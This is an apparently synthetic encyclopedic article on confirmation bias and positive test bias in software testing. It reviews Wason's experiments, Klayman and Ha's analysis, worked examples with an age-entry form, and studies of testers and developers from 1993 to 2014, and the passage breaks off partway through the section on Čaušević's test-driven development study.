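# Confirmation bias and positive test bias in checking code believed to be correct

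## What a positive test is, and when it can reveal an error

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs to find out whether it behaves as it should. *The Art of Software Testing* (Myers, Badgett and Sandler, 2012) describes it as making sure that code does what its designers intended and that it does nothing else. Psychologists, and later software engineers, have studied people's habit of neglecting the second part. People check that a program does what they expect, and seldom look for a case in which it fails.

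A specification describes what a program should do. A positive test checks behaviour that the specification describes. A negative test checks behaviour that it does not describe, such as the response to an input it doesn't cover. Positive test bias is the tendency of testers to run far more positive tests than negative ones. Confirmation bias is a broader term from psychology for the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes, or to interpret evidence as supporting it. Writers on software often treat the two biases as one, but the reasons for distinguishing them come from earlier experiments unrelated to computers.

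### Wason's two tasks

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) reports an experiment in which 29 psychology students tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. The psychologist Peter Wason told each student that 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. The student then wrote down further sets, with a reason for each, and after every set Wason said whether it fitted the rule. Students were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. They could continue after a wrong announcement, for up to 45 minutes in total.

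The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Six of the 29 students named it at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced a rule. Thirteen of the 22 gave one wrong rule, and the other nine gave two or more.

One record shows how this happened. A first-year student aged 19 wrote down 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four sets fitted, and she announced that the rule was to add two each time. No set built by adding two could have shown her the error, because every such set also increases. She next announced that the middle number is the mean of the other two, then that the gaps are equal, then that one always adds the same number. These three are nearly the same idea in different words. She tried 1, 4, 9 only after that, and found the answer 17 minutes in. Another student got the rule right on her first announcement,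 after nine sets. Her fourth set, 6, 4, 2, did not fit, and her fifth, 2, 6, 8, fitted despite its uneven gaps.

The group figures show the same pattern. The six successful students tried an average of eight sets before announcing anything, compared with 3.7 for the 22 who went wrong. Wason also compared the sets each student tried with the reasons the student gave. On average, the six tried 1.79 sets that clashed with a stated reason for every one that agreed. The 22 averaged 0.24, and 15 of them tried no clashing sets.

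A "no" from the experimenter does not by itself show a student that their rule is wrong. The set 6, 4, 2 breaks the true rule, but it also breaks the rule "increasing by two", so a student who believes that rule expects the "no" and gets no evidence against it. As Wason pointed out, only a set that breaks the student's rule but fits the true one, such as 2, 4, 7, can eliminate the student's rule.

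Wason considered other explanations for the students' mistakes. They might have been trying to get out of the room, though they seemed keen and were surprised to be wrong. They might also have assumed that only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6, as in the number-series puzzles they knew. That could explain a first mistake, but it hardly explains why nine students announced another wrong rule after hearing that their first was wrong. Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a problem does not look scientific, and he contrasted this with the philosopher Karl Popper's demand that scientists try to falsify their hypotheses. Çalıklı and Bener (2013), in *Influence of confirmation biases of developers on software quality*, credit Wason's paper with the first use of the term "confirmation bias", but the phrase does not occur in it.

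Wason designed the task so that students who relied only on confirming evidence would almost certainly reach a wrong answer. His figures therefore show what these students did, but are little evidence of how often the same behaviour would mislead them in a problem not designed this way.

Wason's card selection task, from 1966, reduces the problem to a single choice. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant must say which cards to turn over to check the rule that every vowel has an even number behind it. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. The lecture slides *Wason Selection Task* report results from the 1970s in which five of 128 people chose that pair and 42 chose only E. People do better when the rule connects things that go together in everyday life, such as sealed letters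 and the stamps they need.

### Klayman and Ha's correction

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that many of the findings labeled "confirmation bias" could be described more simply. Wason's students were following a positive test strategy, which means testing a hypothesis on cases where it predicts the property in question. In their task, those cases were number sets that they expected to fit. Whether such a test can refute the hypothesis depends on how two sets overlap: H, the cases that the hypothesis predicts will have the property, and T, the cases that actually have it.

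In Wason's task, H lies wholly inside T, because every sequence that increases by two also increases. A positive test therefore always succeeds, and only a case outside H can refute the hypothesis.

Suppose that the experimenter's rule had been "consecutive even numbers" instead. The hypothesis "increasing by two" is now too broad, and T lies inside H. A student who tries 1, 3, 5, a positive test, gets a "no", which shows that the hypothesis is false. Negative tests could never show this, because a set that does not increase by two is never a run of consecutive even numbers. With the rule "three even numbers", the sets partly overlap, and both kinds of test can refute the hypothesis. The positive test 1, 3, 5 gets an unexpected "no", and the negative test 4, 6, 2 gets an unexpected "yes". Klayman and Ha add two limiting cases: every positive test refutes the hypothesis if H and T have nothing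 in common, and no test does if they coincide. When they coincide, proving the hypothesis conclusively would require checking every possible case.

So the advice to "seek disconfirmation" can mean trying cases that one expects to lack the property, or trying the cases most likely to prove one wrong. Popper recommended the second, and those cases may well be positive tests. The two meanings happen to coincide in Wason's task.

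A person who does not know how the sets lie can still ask which kind of test has the better chance of refuting a false hypothesis. Let p(h) and p(t) be the shares of all cases that fall in H and in T. Let z⁺ be the probability that a positive test refutes the hypothesis, and z⁻ the probability that a negative test does. Klayman and Ha show that

z⁺ = 1 − p(t)/p(h) + z⁻ × (1 − p(h))/p(h)

If the hypothesis covers about as many cases as have the property, so that p(h) and p(t) are nearly equal, the first two terms cancel, leaving z⁺ ≈ z⁻ × (1 − p(t))/p(t). The multiplier is greater than 1 whenever fewer than half of all cases have the property. For a disease that affects one person in a hundred, it is 99. Klayman and Ha use AIDS as their example. An investigator who looks for patients among people believed to run no risk will rarely find one, but an investigator who examines people with the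 supposed risk factors will soon meet healthy ones, each of whom counts against the hypothesis.

Wason's task does not meet the size condition. Klayman and Ha estimate that about a sixth of all sets of three numbers drawn from a large range are increasing. Far fewer sets increase by exactly two.

Klayman and Ha describe positive testing as a default that people use when they lack concrete information about the problem or when it makes heavy demands on memory and attention, so people may use it without calculating the odds. They explain the popular choices in the card task in the same way. The E is a case where the rule predicts an even number, and the 4 is a case already known to have one. In their account, people choose these cards because similar choices work well elsewhere. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, later went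 further and fitted the card choices to a model of someone selecting the most informative data.

Confirmation bias is different from positive testing. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, defines the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that are partial to what a person already believes or expects. Positive testing concerns only which cases a person picks, so either can occur without the other. A tester who is convinced that a program is broken may run a positive test without the bias, feeding the program valid inputs in the hope of a crash. Another tester may show the bias after a negative test, watching the program accept an invalid input and deciding that no real user would type it.

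Klayman and Ha illustrate the same distinction with an example from research on personality judgements. People who had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert often chose to ask what the stranger would do to liven up a party. This question is a poor test because introverts and extroverts answer it in much the same way, not because it is a positive test. Asking a suspected introvert "Are you shy?" is also a positive test, but the answer does help distinguish introverts from extroverts.

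Some later writers have not kept to this distinction. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, describe the positive test strategy as examining evidence that confirms a hypothesis instead of searching for evidence against it. The distinction matters in software research because a count of positive and negative tests measures only which cases a tester chose. Concluding that the tester chose them because they believed the code was correct requires separate evidence.

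Wason's figures also may not apply unchanged to testers. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), undergraduates consistently tried to disconfirm hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but changed strategy when they also had to come up with them. A tester with a written specification is arguably closer to the assessing role.

### An age field

One example is a form with the specification "The form accepts ages from 18 to 65." The tester's hypothesis is that the program accepts exactly those ages, so H is the 48 whole numbers from 18 to 65, and T is whatever the program actually accepts. Because the specification is fixed, a refuted hypothesis means that the tester has found a fault in the program, whereas in Wason's puzzle the rule was fixed and a refuted hypothesis meant that the student's guess was wrong.

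Program A contains a single check, `age >= 18`, because its author forgot the upper limit of 65. As in Wason's task, H (ages 18 to 65) lies inside T (ages 18 and over), so a tester could try all 48 valid ages without finding the error. Testing 17 doesn't reveal it either, because the program correctly rejects that age, much as Wason gave the expected "no" to 6, 4, 2. Only an age of 66 or more reveals the error.

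Program B checks `age >= 18 and age < 65`. Its author wrote `<` instead of `<=`, so the program refuses people aged 65. T now lies inside H. The program refuses every age it should refuse, so every negative test passes. The only input that exposes the fault is 65, which is a valid age. A tester who picks one valid age at random has a 1/48 chance of hitting it, and one who picks ten different valid ages at random has only a 21% chance.

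The faults also differ in how easy they are to find. Suppose the field takes whole numbers from 0 to 120. Program A then wrongly accepts 55 of the 73 invalid ages, so a randomly chosen invalid age exposes its fault about three times in four. Trying one or two invalid ages will probably reveal the fault, which valid ages can never reveal. Finding Program B's fault requires a particular positive test, and running more tests of either kind without choosing them carefully is a slow way to find it.

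The standard method for choosing inputs here is to divide them into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat alike. The three classes are ages below 18, from 18 to 65, and above 65. Testing one input from the middle of each class, say 10, 40 and 80, reveals the error in Program A but not the one in Program B. Testers also use boundary values, which are inputs at the edge of a class or just beyond it, where confusing `<` with `<=` changes the result. Testing the boundary values 17, 18, 65 and 66 reveals the errors in both programs.

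The other ways in which the sets can lie also have their counterparts in code:

| How H and T lie | What the program accepts | Valid ages that expose the fault | Other ages that expose the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| H inside T | 18 and over (Program A) | none | 66 and over |
| T inside H | 18 to 64 (Program B) | 65 | none |
| Partial overlap | 19 and over | 18 | 66 and over |
| Nothing in common | only ages below 18 or above 65 | all 48 | all |
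| Identical | 18 to 65 | no fault to find | no fault to find |

Before running any tests, the tester cannot know which row applies. Klayman and Ha's case for positive testing assumes a hypothesis of about the right size. Program B meets that assumption because it accepts 47 ages and the specification lists 48, but Program A accepts 103 of the 121 possible ages. A forgotten check tends to make a program accept too much, because it lets in inputs that the programmer never thought about. If forgotten checks are common among real faults, positive testing will serve testers worse than it serves people in Klayman and Ha's everyday examples. This is an inference from the set analysis, which doesn't show how common such faults are.

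In the bottom row, every test passes for the right reason. A tester could prove that this row applies by running all 121 ages, but few programs have so few possible inputs. This is why the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said, in a remark quoted in the lecture slides *Testing*, that testing can show the presence of errors but never their absence.

In Wason's experiment, the experimenter knew the rule and always answered correctly. A software tester instead needs a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether a test's output is right. It may be a person looking at the screen, or an assertion, a line of test code that compares the output with an expected value. The expected result should be written down before the test runs. According to *Software Testing Principles*, a section of the second edition of *The Art of Software Testing*, even people who set out to find errors have a subconscious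 desire to see the correct result. Without a written expected result, they will therefore probably accept a plausible wrong answer as right. That would be confirmation bias in reading a result, and it could happen after a positive or a negative test.

The specification gives the expected result for an age of 40 but, strictly speaking, not for 66, since it lists only the ages that the form accepts. The tester has to infer that the form should refuse all others, and perhaps ask someone whether it should show a message. Negative tests thus tend to take more thought than positive ones, and a tester might run few of them for that reason alone.

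The wording of the specification also determines which tests count as negative. If the specification adds "The form rejects every other age", an input of 66 becomes a positive test, because the specification now states what should happen. A 1980 experiment by Ryan Tweney and colleagues, described by Klayman and Ha, suggests that such wording may also change behaviour. The experiment kept Wason's rule but labelled sets that fitted it "DAX" and all others "MED", so participants had two named rules to discover instead of one rule and its absence. They ran even fewer negative tests than usual but did much better, because they ran positive tests of both rules. The number of positive and negative tests that a study counts therefore depends on how much its specifications spell out.

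All of this assumes that somebody runs the program. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter of a reference guide to software engineering, defines testing as always involving this, but code review does not require it. In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before the team accepts it. A reviewer of Program A can see the line `age >= 18` and notice that it has no upper limit without ever thinking of the number 66. But no failing output draws attention to the gap. The reviewer has to notice the missing limit unprompted and also act as the oracle. A reviewer's choice of what to look at leaves fewer traces than positive and negative tests, which are easy to count, so researchers have had to measure it by other means.

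### Myers's definition of testing

Practitioners had written about the habit before anyone measured it in testers. Glenford Myers published the first edition of *The Art of Software Testing* in 1979, and the third edition keeps its philosophy. According to Myers and colleagues, a main cause of poor testing is that most programmers wrongly define testing as showing that a program works or that it contains no errors. They define it as "the process of executing a program with the intent of finding errors", and tell testers to assume that the program contains errors.

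The reason it gives is psychological. People's goals steer them even when they do not notice. Someone who wants to show that a program works will tend to select data that are unlikely to make it fail, while someone who wants to show that it is faulty will select data that are more likely to do so. The passage cites no experiment for this.

The book includes a small exercise in which readers write test data for a program that takes three whole numbers as the sides of a triangle and reports whether the triangle is scalene, isosceles or equilateral. They then score themselves on 14 questions. Four ask about valid triangles, which the specification covers. Nine ask about inputs it never mentions, such as a side of zero, a negative side, the impossible triangle 1, 2, 4, and two numbers instead of three. The last asks whether the reader wrote down the expected output for every test. The authors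 report that, in their experience, highly qualified professionals score 7.8 on average, but they do not say how many people they scored or under what conditions. A reader who wrote only positive tests could score at most five. If the average is right, these professionals tried some inputs outside the specification but left out many.

Myers's advice concerns the tester's aim and does not favour negative tests. In Klayman and Ha's terms, he asks testers to pick the cases most likely to prove them wrong, whether those are positive or negative tests. A tester who set out to break Program B, for example, would type 65, a valid age. Myers's argument also contains two claims that an experiment could check: that testers left to themselves choose tests unlikely to fail, and that a different aim, or a different belief about the code, would change their choices. Experiments on software testers began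 to examine the first claim in 1993.

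## The first experiments on software testers, 1993 and 1994

Myers claimed that testers left to themselves choose tests unlikely to fail. A simple way to check this is to give people a program to test and record what they try. Laura Leventhal, Barbee Teasley, Clifford Mynatt, Diane Rohlman and Keith Instone did this in a series of studies. Most earlier demonstrations of positive testing had used abstract problems like Wason's, and the group expected to find the same behaviour in practical work.

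Three publications report the results. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 1993) reviewed the group's findings to that point. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) described two experiments on functional testing, in which testers compare a program's behaviour with its specification without relying on the code. *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman, 1994) reported an experiment on three possible influences on the bias, and a study in which testers talked aloud as they worked. The publications share most of their authors, and the review draws on the group's own studies, so they are not three independent confirmations.

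The participants differed in expertise, but the "advanced" testers in the 1994 experiments were computer science students in their final undergraduate years or in graduate school. The label refers to their studies, not to years of paid testing. The title of the 1993 review mentions professionals, but its abstract uses the looser term "skilled computer scientists". This evidence doesn't show how people who test software for a living would have behaved.

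### How the researchers classed tests

The researchers sorted tests by equivalence classes and boundary conditions. A test counted as positive if its input came from a valid class and negative if it came from an invalid class. For the form that accepts ages from 18 to 65, an input of 40 would be positive, and inputs of 10 and 80 would be negative.

This is not quite the same as asking whether the specification states the behaviour under test. The difference matters because the group also varied how much the specification covered, using three levels. The age form can illustrate them, although it was not one of the programs in the experiments:

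| Level of specification | What it contains | How it might read for the age form |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | a sketch of the features | "The form asks for the applicant's age." |
| Positive only | what the program does with valid inputs | "The form accepts ages from 18 to 65." |
| Positive and negative | what it does with valid and invalid inputs | "The form accepts ages from 18 to 65. It rejects any other age and shows an error message." |

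Suppose the intended range is the same at all three levels. An age of 70 then belongs to an invalid class at every level, so the researchers' method would always count it as a negative test. By the other definition, it is a positive test at the third level. A tester who only checks each sentence of the fullest specification will run tests that the researchers would count as negative, without ever going beyond the document.

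Neither method of classifying tests captures what the tester was trying to do. In their 1993 review, Leventhal and colleagues describe positive tests as ones designed to show that "the program works", and contrast them with tests that challenge the program. But typing 65 into Program B challenges the program with a valid input, so counting by equivalence class makes it a positive test. Conversely, someone who types 10, expecting the form to refuse it, has run a negative test to confirm that the program works.

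### Four positive tests to each negative one

The best-known result comes from the 1993 review, in which Leventhal and colleagues found that testers ran about four times as many positive tests as tests that challenged the program. They saw this bias both in naturalistic testing tasks and in tasks modelled on common laboratory experiments, which makes it less likely that one artificial puzzle produced it.

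The four-to-one ratio of positive to negative tests is hard to interpret without knowing what a good set of tests would have looked like. For the age form, taking one input from the middle of each class gives one positive test and two negative ones, while taking the four boundary values gives two of each. Four to one is lopsided by either standard. But a careful tester could reasonably run more positive tests than negative ones on a program with a dozen features and only a few ways to enter something invalid. The ratio is also an overall figure, so it does not show how the balance varied between people or programs.

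In the experiments of Teasley and colleagues, participants tended to test only what the specification said the software was supposed to do. This is a more serious failing than a high ratio of positive to negative tests. A tester who runs forty positive tests and ten negative ones has at least looked outside the specified behaviour, whereas one who runs only positive tests will never find a fault like Program A's.

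### Expertise and fuller specifications

Both 1994 articles report that expertise reduced positive test bias without removing it. Leventhal and colleagues found strong evidence of the bias in every condition of their experiment, though it appeared to weaken as expertise increased. Teasley and colleagues also report that expertise only partly mitigated the bias. The abstracts of the two articles give no figures for the reduction.

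The difference has several plausible explanations. Advanced students have probably learned about equivalence classes and boundary values, and have seen more programs fail on unexpected input. They may also find the program easier to understand, which leaves them more attention for unusual cases. This last explanation would fit Klayman and Ha's description of positive testing as a default under heavy mental demands. Comparing the groups cannot separate these explanations, because people with more expertise differ from novices in all these ways at once.

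Fuller specifications also appeared to reduce the bias, but the evidence for this is a little weaker, since only one of the two experiments by Teasley's group supported it. The experiment in the other 1994 article also suggested this effect, and its authors concluded that complete and thorough specifications are important for effective testing.

The way tests were classified complicates this finding. The fullest specification describes invalid inputs, which gives testers a list of negative tests to run, so they could run more of them just by following the specification as they always had. The result would then show that testers check what they read, not that a fuller specification makes them more inclined to look for failure. The reason may not matter to a team that just wants the tests run, since reading that the form rejects other ages prompts someone to type 70, which exposes Program A's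 fault.

With a fuller specification, testers also know what result to expect from an invalid input, so they have less to work out before running a negative test. Researchers could separate this effect from that of mentioning invalid inputs by telling one group only which inputs are invalid, and telling another group also what the program should do with them.

The 1993 review reports that skilled computer scientists who had no actual specification invented one to test, and still showed positive test bias. For example, someone told only that a form asks for an age might assume that it should accept any adult, and then try 25, 40 and 60. This tester has tested their own hypothesis on cases where it predicts success, much as Wason's students did.

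### Where the testers' hypotheses came from

Test counts don't show what testers were trying to learn. In the talk-aloud study, Leventhal and colleagues had testers say what they were thinking as they worked, to find out what hypotheses the testers generated. The recordings again showed biased testing and supported the idea that the program specification drives testers' hypotheses.

This suggests that the bias could come simply from working through the specification sentence by sentence. A tester reads that the form accepts ages from 18 to 65, asks "Does it accept 40?", types 40, and moves on to the next sentence. The specification doesn't mention negative numbers or empty fields, so the tester has to think of those cases unaided. The tester need not believe that the program works, since someone who suspected it was full of errors could run the same tests in the same order.

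Later writers have often attributed testers' preference for tests that confirm the expected behaviour to confirmation bias. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of research on such biases, gives this explanation. The experiments of the 1990s are weaker evidence for it than for the preference itself. The researchers varied expertise, specifications and errors, but did not set out to compare testers who believed a program was correct with testers who believed it was faulty. Belief that the code was correct may well have contributed, but a specification that describes mostly valid behaviour could lead testers to write many positive tests without it.

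People who talk aloud as they work report only the thoughts they can put into words, and a tester may not mention an assumption that seems too obvious to state, such as "this program probably works." The study therefore supports a role for the specification but does not rule out a role for belief.

### Errors in the program

The third factor, whether the program contained errors, comes closest to testing the effect of believing that code is correct. A tester who sees a program fail has a reason to stop trusting it and might then look for more errors. If so, testers should run a larger share of negative tests on a program with errors than on one without.

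The published accounts disagree on how program errors affect positive test bias. According to the 1993 abstract, "the presence/absence of program errors may reduce positive test bias". Leventhal and colleagues reported in the abstract of their 1994 article that the presence of errors increased the bias in some cases. Later researchers summarising that article treated the effect of errors as inconclusive.

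The two abstracts may conflict less than they seem. The phrase "presence/absence" doesn't specify whether the presence or the absence of errors reduces the bias, so both statements could be true if testers were less biased when a program contained no errors. But "in some cases" implies that the effect was not consistent, and "inconclusive" is the safest reading of the evidence as a whole. The group linked the unclear result to the types of software in the studies.

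The type of software and the type of error could affect which tests people choose. A tester who tries only valid ages never sees Program A fail, so its error cannot affect the tester's beliefs or later choices. A version of the form that rejects everyone over 40 would fail almost at once. The researchers thought testers might respond to a failure by looking for more errors of the same kind, and so move towards negative testing. But a tester might instead investigate the failure by trying 41, 45, 50 and 60. That would be a sensible way to find the cause, but it would increase the count of positive tests, because all four ages are valid.

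Even a clear result would have been only indirect evidence of how belief in a program's correctness affects testing. Putting an error into a program changes what testers believe only if they notice it, and those who run few negative tests will miss some errors as a result. A more direct experiment would give everyone the same program and tell some of them that it had already passed a careful check.

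### From few negative tests to ineffective testing

The title of the article by Teasley and colleagues presents positive testing as a reason why software testing is sometimes ineffective. This claim requires evidence that testers run few negative tests and that they find fewer faults as a result. The experiments support the first point. None of the three abstracts reports how many errors the participants found, or whether those who ran more negative tests found more. The other 1994 article makes a more cautious claim, that the bias "may have a seriously detrimental effect on the quality of testing".

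The age form shows why the second step needs its own evidence. Suppose that a tester runs ten different tests, picking valid ages at random from 18 to 65 and invalid ones at random from the rest of the range 0 to 120. The chance of exposing each program's fault is then:

| Ten tests | Program A (no upper limit) | Program B (refuses 65) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 valid ages | 0% | 21% |
| 8 valid, 2 invalid | 94% | 17% |
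| 2 valid, 8 invalid | over 99% | 4% |

The middle row has the four-to-one ratio of the 1993 review. A tester using that ratio will very probably catch Program A's fault. Reversing it would improve those odds only a little and would make Program B's fault even harder to find. The large loss comes from running no negative tests. Real programs have many more kinds of invalid input than this form, so two negative tests would usually cover much less. Still, a four-to-one ratio does not by itself show that testing was ineffective, and how much it hurts detection depends on which faults the program contains.

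Later researchers counted the errors that each kind of test found. In *Quality of Testing in Test Driven Development*, Čaušević, Punnekkat and Sundmark ran 14 master's students' tests on one another's programs. The 71 negative tests detected 348 errors, while the 146 positive tests detected 226. In *Effects of Negative Testing on TDD*, Causevic, Shukla and colleagues (2013) found a similar result in industry, where negative tests made up 29% of all tests and revealed 71% of the defects found. Both experiments support the concern raised by Leventhal and Teasley's group, but they do not show how many more defects a less biased tester would have found.

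## Whether the habit costs defects: studies from 2010 to 2014

Two lines of research looked for evidence that positive test bias leaves defects in software. Çalıklı and Bener gave software developers Wason's puzzles and compared their answers with defect records for their companies' commercial software. They had no record of anyone's tests. Čaušević and colleagues, at Mälardalen University in Sweden, collected the tests that people wrote for a small program and counted how often each kind failed, but without an independent list of the program's defects. (Some of the papers spell the lead authors' names Calikli and Causevic.)

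### Scoring developers with Wason's puzzles

In their 2013 study, Çalıklı and Bener gave each developer Wason's number task individually. The developers also answered 24 written problems modelled on the card task. Eight were abstract, like the original with its letters and numbers, seven had everyday themes, and nine were about software.

The researchers compared the number task to testing a program against its specification, because both require choosing a few inputs from far too many to try. They compared the card task to checking the logic of the code itself. Suppose a developer wants to confirm that every object of the type "Controller" has received its starting values. If the code also contains objects of unknown type, the developer must inspect both the known Controllers and any objects without starting values, in case one of those is a Controller, just as someone doing the card task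 must turn over the 7.

The researchers used the number task to calculate Wason's ratio, which divides the number of sets that clashed with a developer's stated reason by the number that agreed with it. The ratio averaged 2.43 for developers who got the rule right the first time and 0.75 for the others, the same pattern that Wason found in his students. The researchers also recorded how many of each developer's sets broke the true rule, and how often the developer announced several rules in a row without trying a set in between.

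The card answers measured both accuracy and style. Someone who picks D and 3 to check "every D has a 3 behind it" may be trying to verify the rule, or may just be picking the symbols it mentions. Negative rules help separate the two. For "no D has a 3 behind it", someone matching symbols still picks D and 3, while someone trying to verify the rule picks D and 7.

Calikli and Bener (2010), in *Empirical analyses of the factors affecting confirmation bias*, also scored how severely each set of numbers tested the possible rules, by counting how many of 27 rules drawn from their participants' announcements it eliminated. The set 8, 10, 12 eliminates five of these rules and the set 1, 4, 9 eliminates 18, although both fit Wason's true rule. People score higher on this measure when they choose sets that could expose a mistake, whether or not they expect the sets to fit, so it is closer to Popper's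 advice than a count of negative tests is.

Together, the scores cover more than confirmation bias as psychologists define it. Çalıklı and Bener extended the term to include an "incompetency to apply strategies to try to fail software code". By this definition, a developer who wants to break the code but does not know how counts as biased. A poor score could therefore reflect weak logic or haste rather than attachment to a belief.

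### Puzzle scores and defective files

Calikli and Bener (2010), in *Preliminary analysis of the effects of confirmation bias on software defect density*, compared such puzzle scores with defects in the work of one team at a large European telecommunications company. Most files had been written by several developers, so the researchers analysed 124 groups of developers, matching each group to the files that exactly those people had created or changed. They defined a group's defect density as the share of its files that had defects, then used linear regression to predict it from the puzzle scores.

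The adjusted R² was 0.42, meaning that the scores accounted for about 42% of the variation in defect density between groups, after a correction for the number of scores in the equation. A regression usually fits the data used to build it better than new data, and the researchers estimated an R² of 0.33 for new observations (the predictive R²). They concluded that the scores "are not direct indicators of software defect density", but considered the result important because many other things also affect defects.

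In 2013, Çalıklı and Bener examined the scores one at a time, using five datasets from two companies. On each measure, a group took the score of the member who appeared most biased, on the principle that a group performs only as well as its weakest part. The main correlations were:

| Measure | Correlation with share of defective files |
|---|---|
| Abstract card problems answered with "no insight" (picking only cards that the rule mentions) | +0.54 |
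| Average number of rules announced in a row without a new set | +0.53 |
| Card problems answered in a verifying way | +0.37 |
| Number sets that broke the true rule | −0.35 |
| Ratio of clashing to agreeing sets | −0.25 |
| Score on abstract card problems | −0.24 |
| Rules announced per minute | −0.45 |
| Score on everyday card problems | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Score on software card problems | +0.04 (not significant) |
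| Card problems answered in a falsifying way | −0.09 (not significant) |

The first six results matched the researchers' predictions, and some of the correlations are large for research on behaviour. The other four are less favourable. The researchers had predicted that people who announced many rules per minute would rush their testing and leave more defects. The published correlation is negative, so groups with faster announcers had fewer defective files, but the researchers counted it as support for their prediction.

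The software problems most resembled the developers' own work, but scores on them had almost no relation to defects. Çalıklı and Bener explain that most developers could solve problems with a familiar theme, so scores differed little between groups. That is plausible, but it also suggests that developers who fail an abstract puzzle can often reason correctly about software. This weakens the case for using the abstract puzzles to represent how people test.

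The same developers can also appear in many groups. The five datasets involved at most 43 developers, but the published correlations and p-values imply about 290 groups. One of the telecommunications projects had only four developers, who could form 15 groups. Because each group takes its most biased member's score, those 15 groups would have at most four different scores on any measure, and eight would share the most biased developer's score. If that person worked on the most defect-prone part of the product, up to eight data points would link bias with defects. The p-values assume that these data points are independent, so they make the result look more certain than it is.

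The 2010 regression has the same weakness, since as few as seven people could form 124 groups. Predictive R² is usually calculated by leaving out one group at a time. If it was calculated that way here, it does not remove the weakness, because the people in the omitted group can still be in the data as members of other groups.

The scoring rule may also have produced some of the correlation by itself. A larger group is more likely to include someone with a poor score, so files that many people have worked on tend to have worse scores. Such files may also have more defects because people change them more often. In the project with four developers, more than half of the puzzle measures had correlations of at least 0.70 with measures of how the code had changed, which included the number of people who had worked on a file. The highest correlation was 0.94.

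Even a sound correlation would not show how the developers tested, because nobody observed their tests. Çalıklı and Bener inferred this from the defect rate. But a file is defective only if someone makes a mistake and nobody catches it, and developers who reason well may make fewer mistakes. The researchers acknowledged that the scores might be related to intelligence and reasoning ability, and proposed comparing them with IQ scores and watching developers test their own code.

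### Predicting which files have defects

In the second part of their 2013 study, Çalıklı and Bener examined whether the puzzle scores could help a manager find defective files. They trained a simple statistical classifier on nine tenths of the files in a dataset and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this 100 times with different splits. They compared the scores with two conventional sources of information, the code's change history and measures of its structure such as length and complexity.

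The table gives their "balance" measure, which combines the share of defective files found with the share of sound files wrongly flagged. A perfect classifier scores 1, and flagging half the files at random scores 0.5. The approximate numbers of defective files are each dataset's size multiplied by its published defect rate.

| Dataset | Defective files | Puzzle scores only | Structure only | Changes only | Structure and changes | All three |
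|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business planning software | about 220 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Telecom 1 | about 90 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Telecom 2 | about 45 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Telecom 3 | about 6 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Telecom 4 | about 3 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The puzzle scores alone did about as well as either conventional source, which is surprising since they have nothing to do with a file's contents. But they added little when combined with the other two. Performance clearly improved in Telecom 1 and got worse in Telecom 3, and the researchers concluded there was no significant improvement overall. The best results came from datasets with so few defective files that one or two could change the results considerably.

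Using only the puzzle scores, the classifier flagged between 60% and 93% of the defective files and between 15% and 38% of the sound ones. In the business planning software, it would flag about 200 of the roughly 220 defective files, along with about 920 sound ones. A manager who checked the flagged files would find that most were sound, though defects would be more common in the flagged files than in the product as a whole.

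The comparable performance is also weaker evidence about bias than it seems. The researchers divided the data by file, so files by the same developers could appear in both the training and the test data. The classifier could have used the puzzle scores to identify developers and learned whose files tended to have defects. Another measurement that distinguished the developers might have worked nearly as well, even if it had nothing to do with bias. A stricter test would predict defects for developers who were absent from the training data, or shuffle the scores among developers to see whether performance fell.

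### Who scored as less biased

In 2010, Calikli and Bener studied factors affecting confirmation bias in 36 employees of a large telecommunications company and 28 graduate students. They concluded that people with stronger reasoning and hypothesis-testing skills showed less bias, regardless of their experience in development or testing. In the 1994 experiments, advanced students had shown less positive test bias than novices, but those experiments measured how people tested software, whereas the 2010 study used puzzles.

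Calikli, Arslan and Bener (2010), in *Confirmation Bias in Software Development and Testing*, reached the same conclusion with 88 people and extended it to company size. The two samples probably overlap, as both include 28 graduate students and employees of a large telecommunications company. The results on company size were more mixed than the conclusion suggests. The 34 people from the large company and the 26 from three smaller ones did not differ significantly on the abstract card problems, but the large-company group did significantly better on two measures from the number task.

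In *Empirical Analysis of Factors Affecting Confirmation Bias Levels of Software Engineers*, Calikli and Bener (2015, first published in 2014) combined the measures into a single score and again found low bias among people with logical and hypothesis-testing skills. This finding is partly circular, because the bias score itself comes from logic puzzles. It also does not show that training in logic would reduce defects, although the researchers had recommended such training in 2010.

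The same article reports interviews that provide the closest link between the puzzles and actual testing. Calikli and Bener interviewed developers and managers from three projects, two of which had better puzzle scores than the third. They report that negative tests were routine in the two better-scoring projects and that developers on one project ran only positive tests. That project is presumably the third, although the article names one of the better-scoring projects again at that point. If so, the interviews support the theory, but three projects in two companies could differ in many other ways, including what their managers required.

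### Everyone's tests on everyone's code

Čaušević and colleagues studied tests directly instead of using puzzles. In 2011, they asked 14 master's students to write and test a program that calculates bowling scores. Half the students used test-driven development, writing each test before the code that should pass it, and the other half wrote their tests afterwards. All the programs had to have the same programming interface, so the researchers could run every student's tests on every other student's program.

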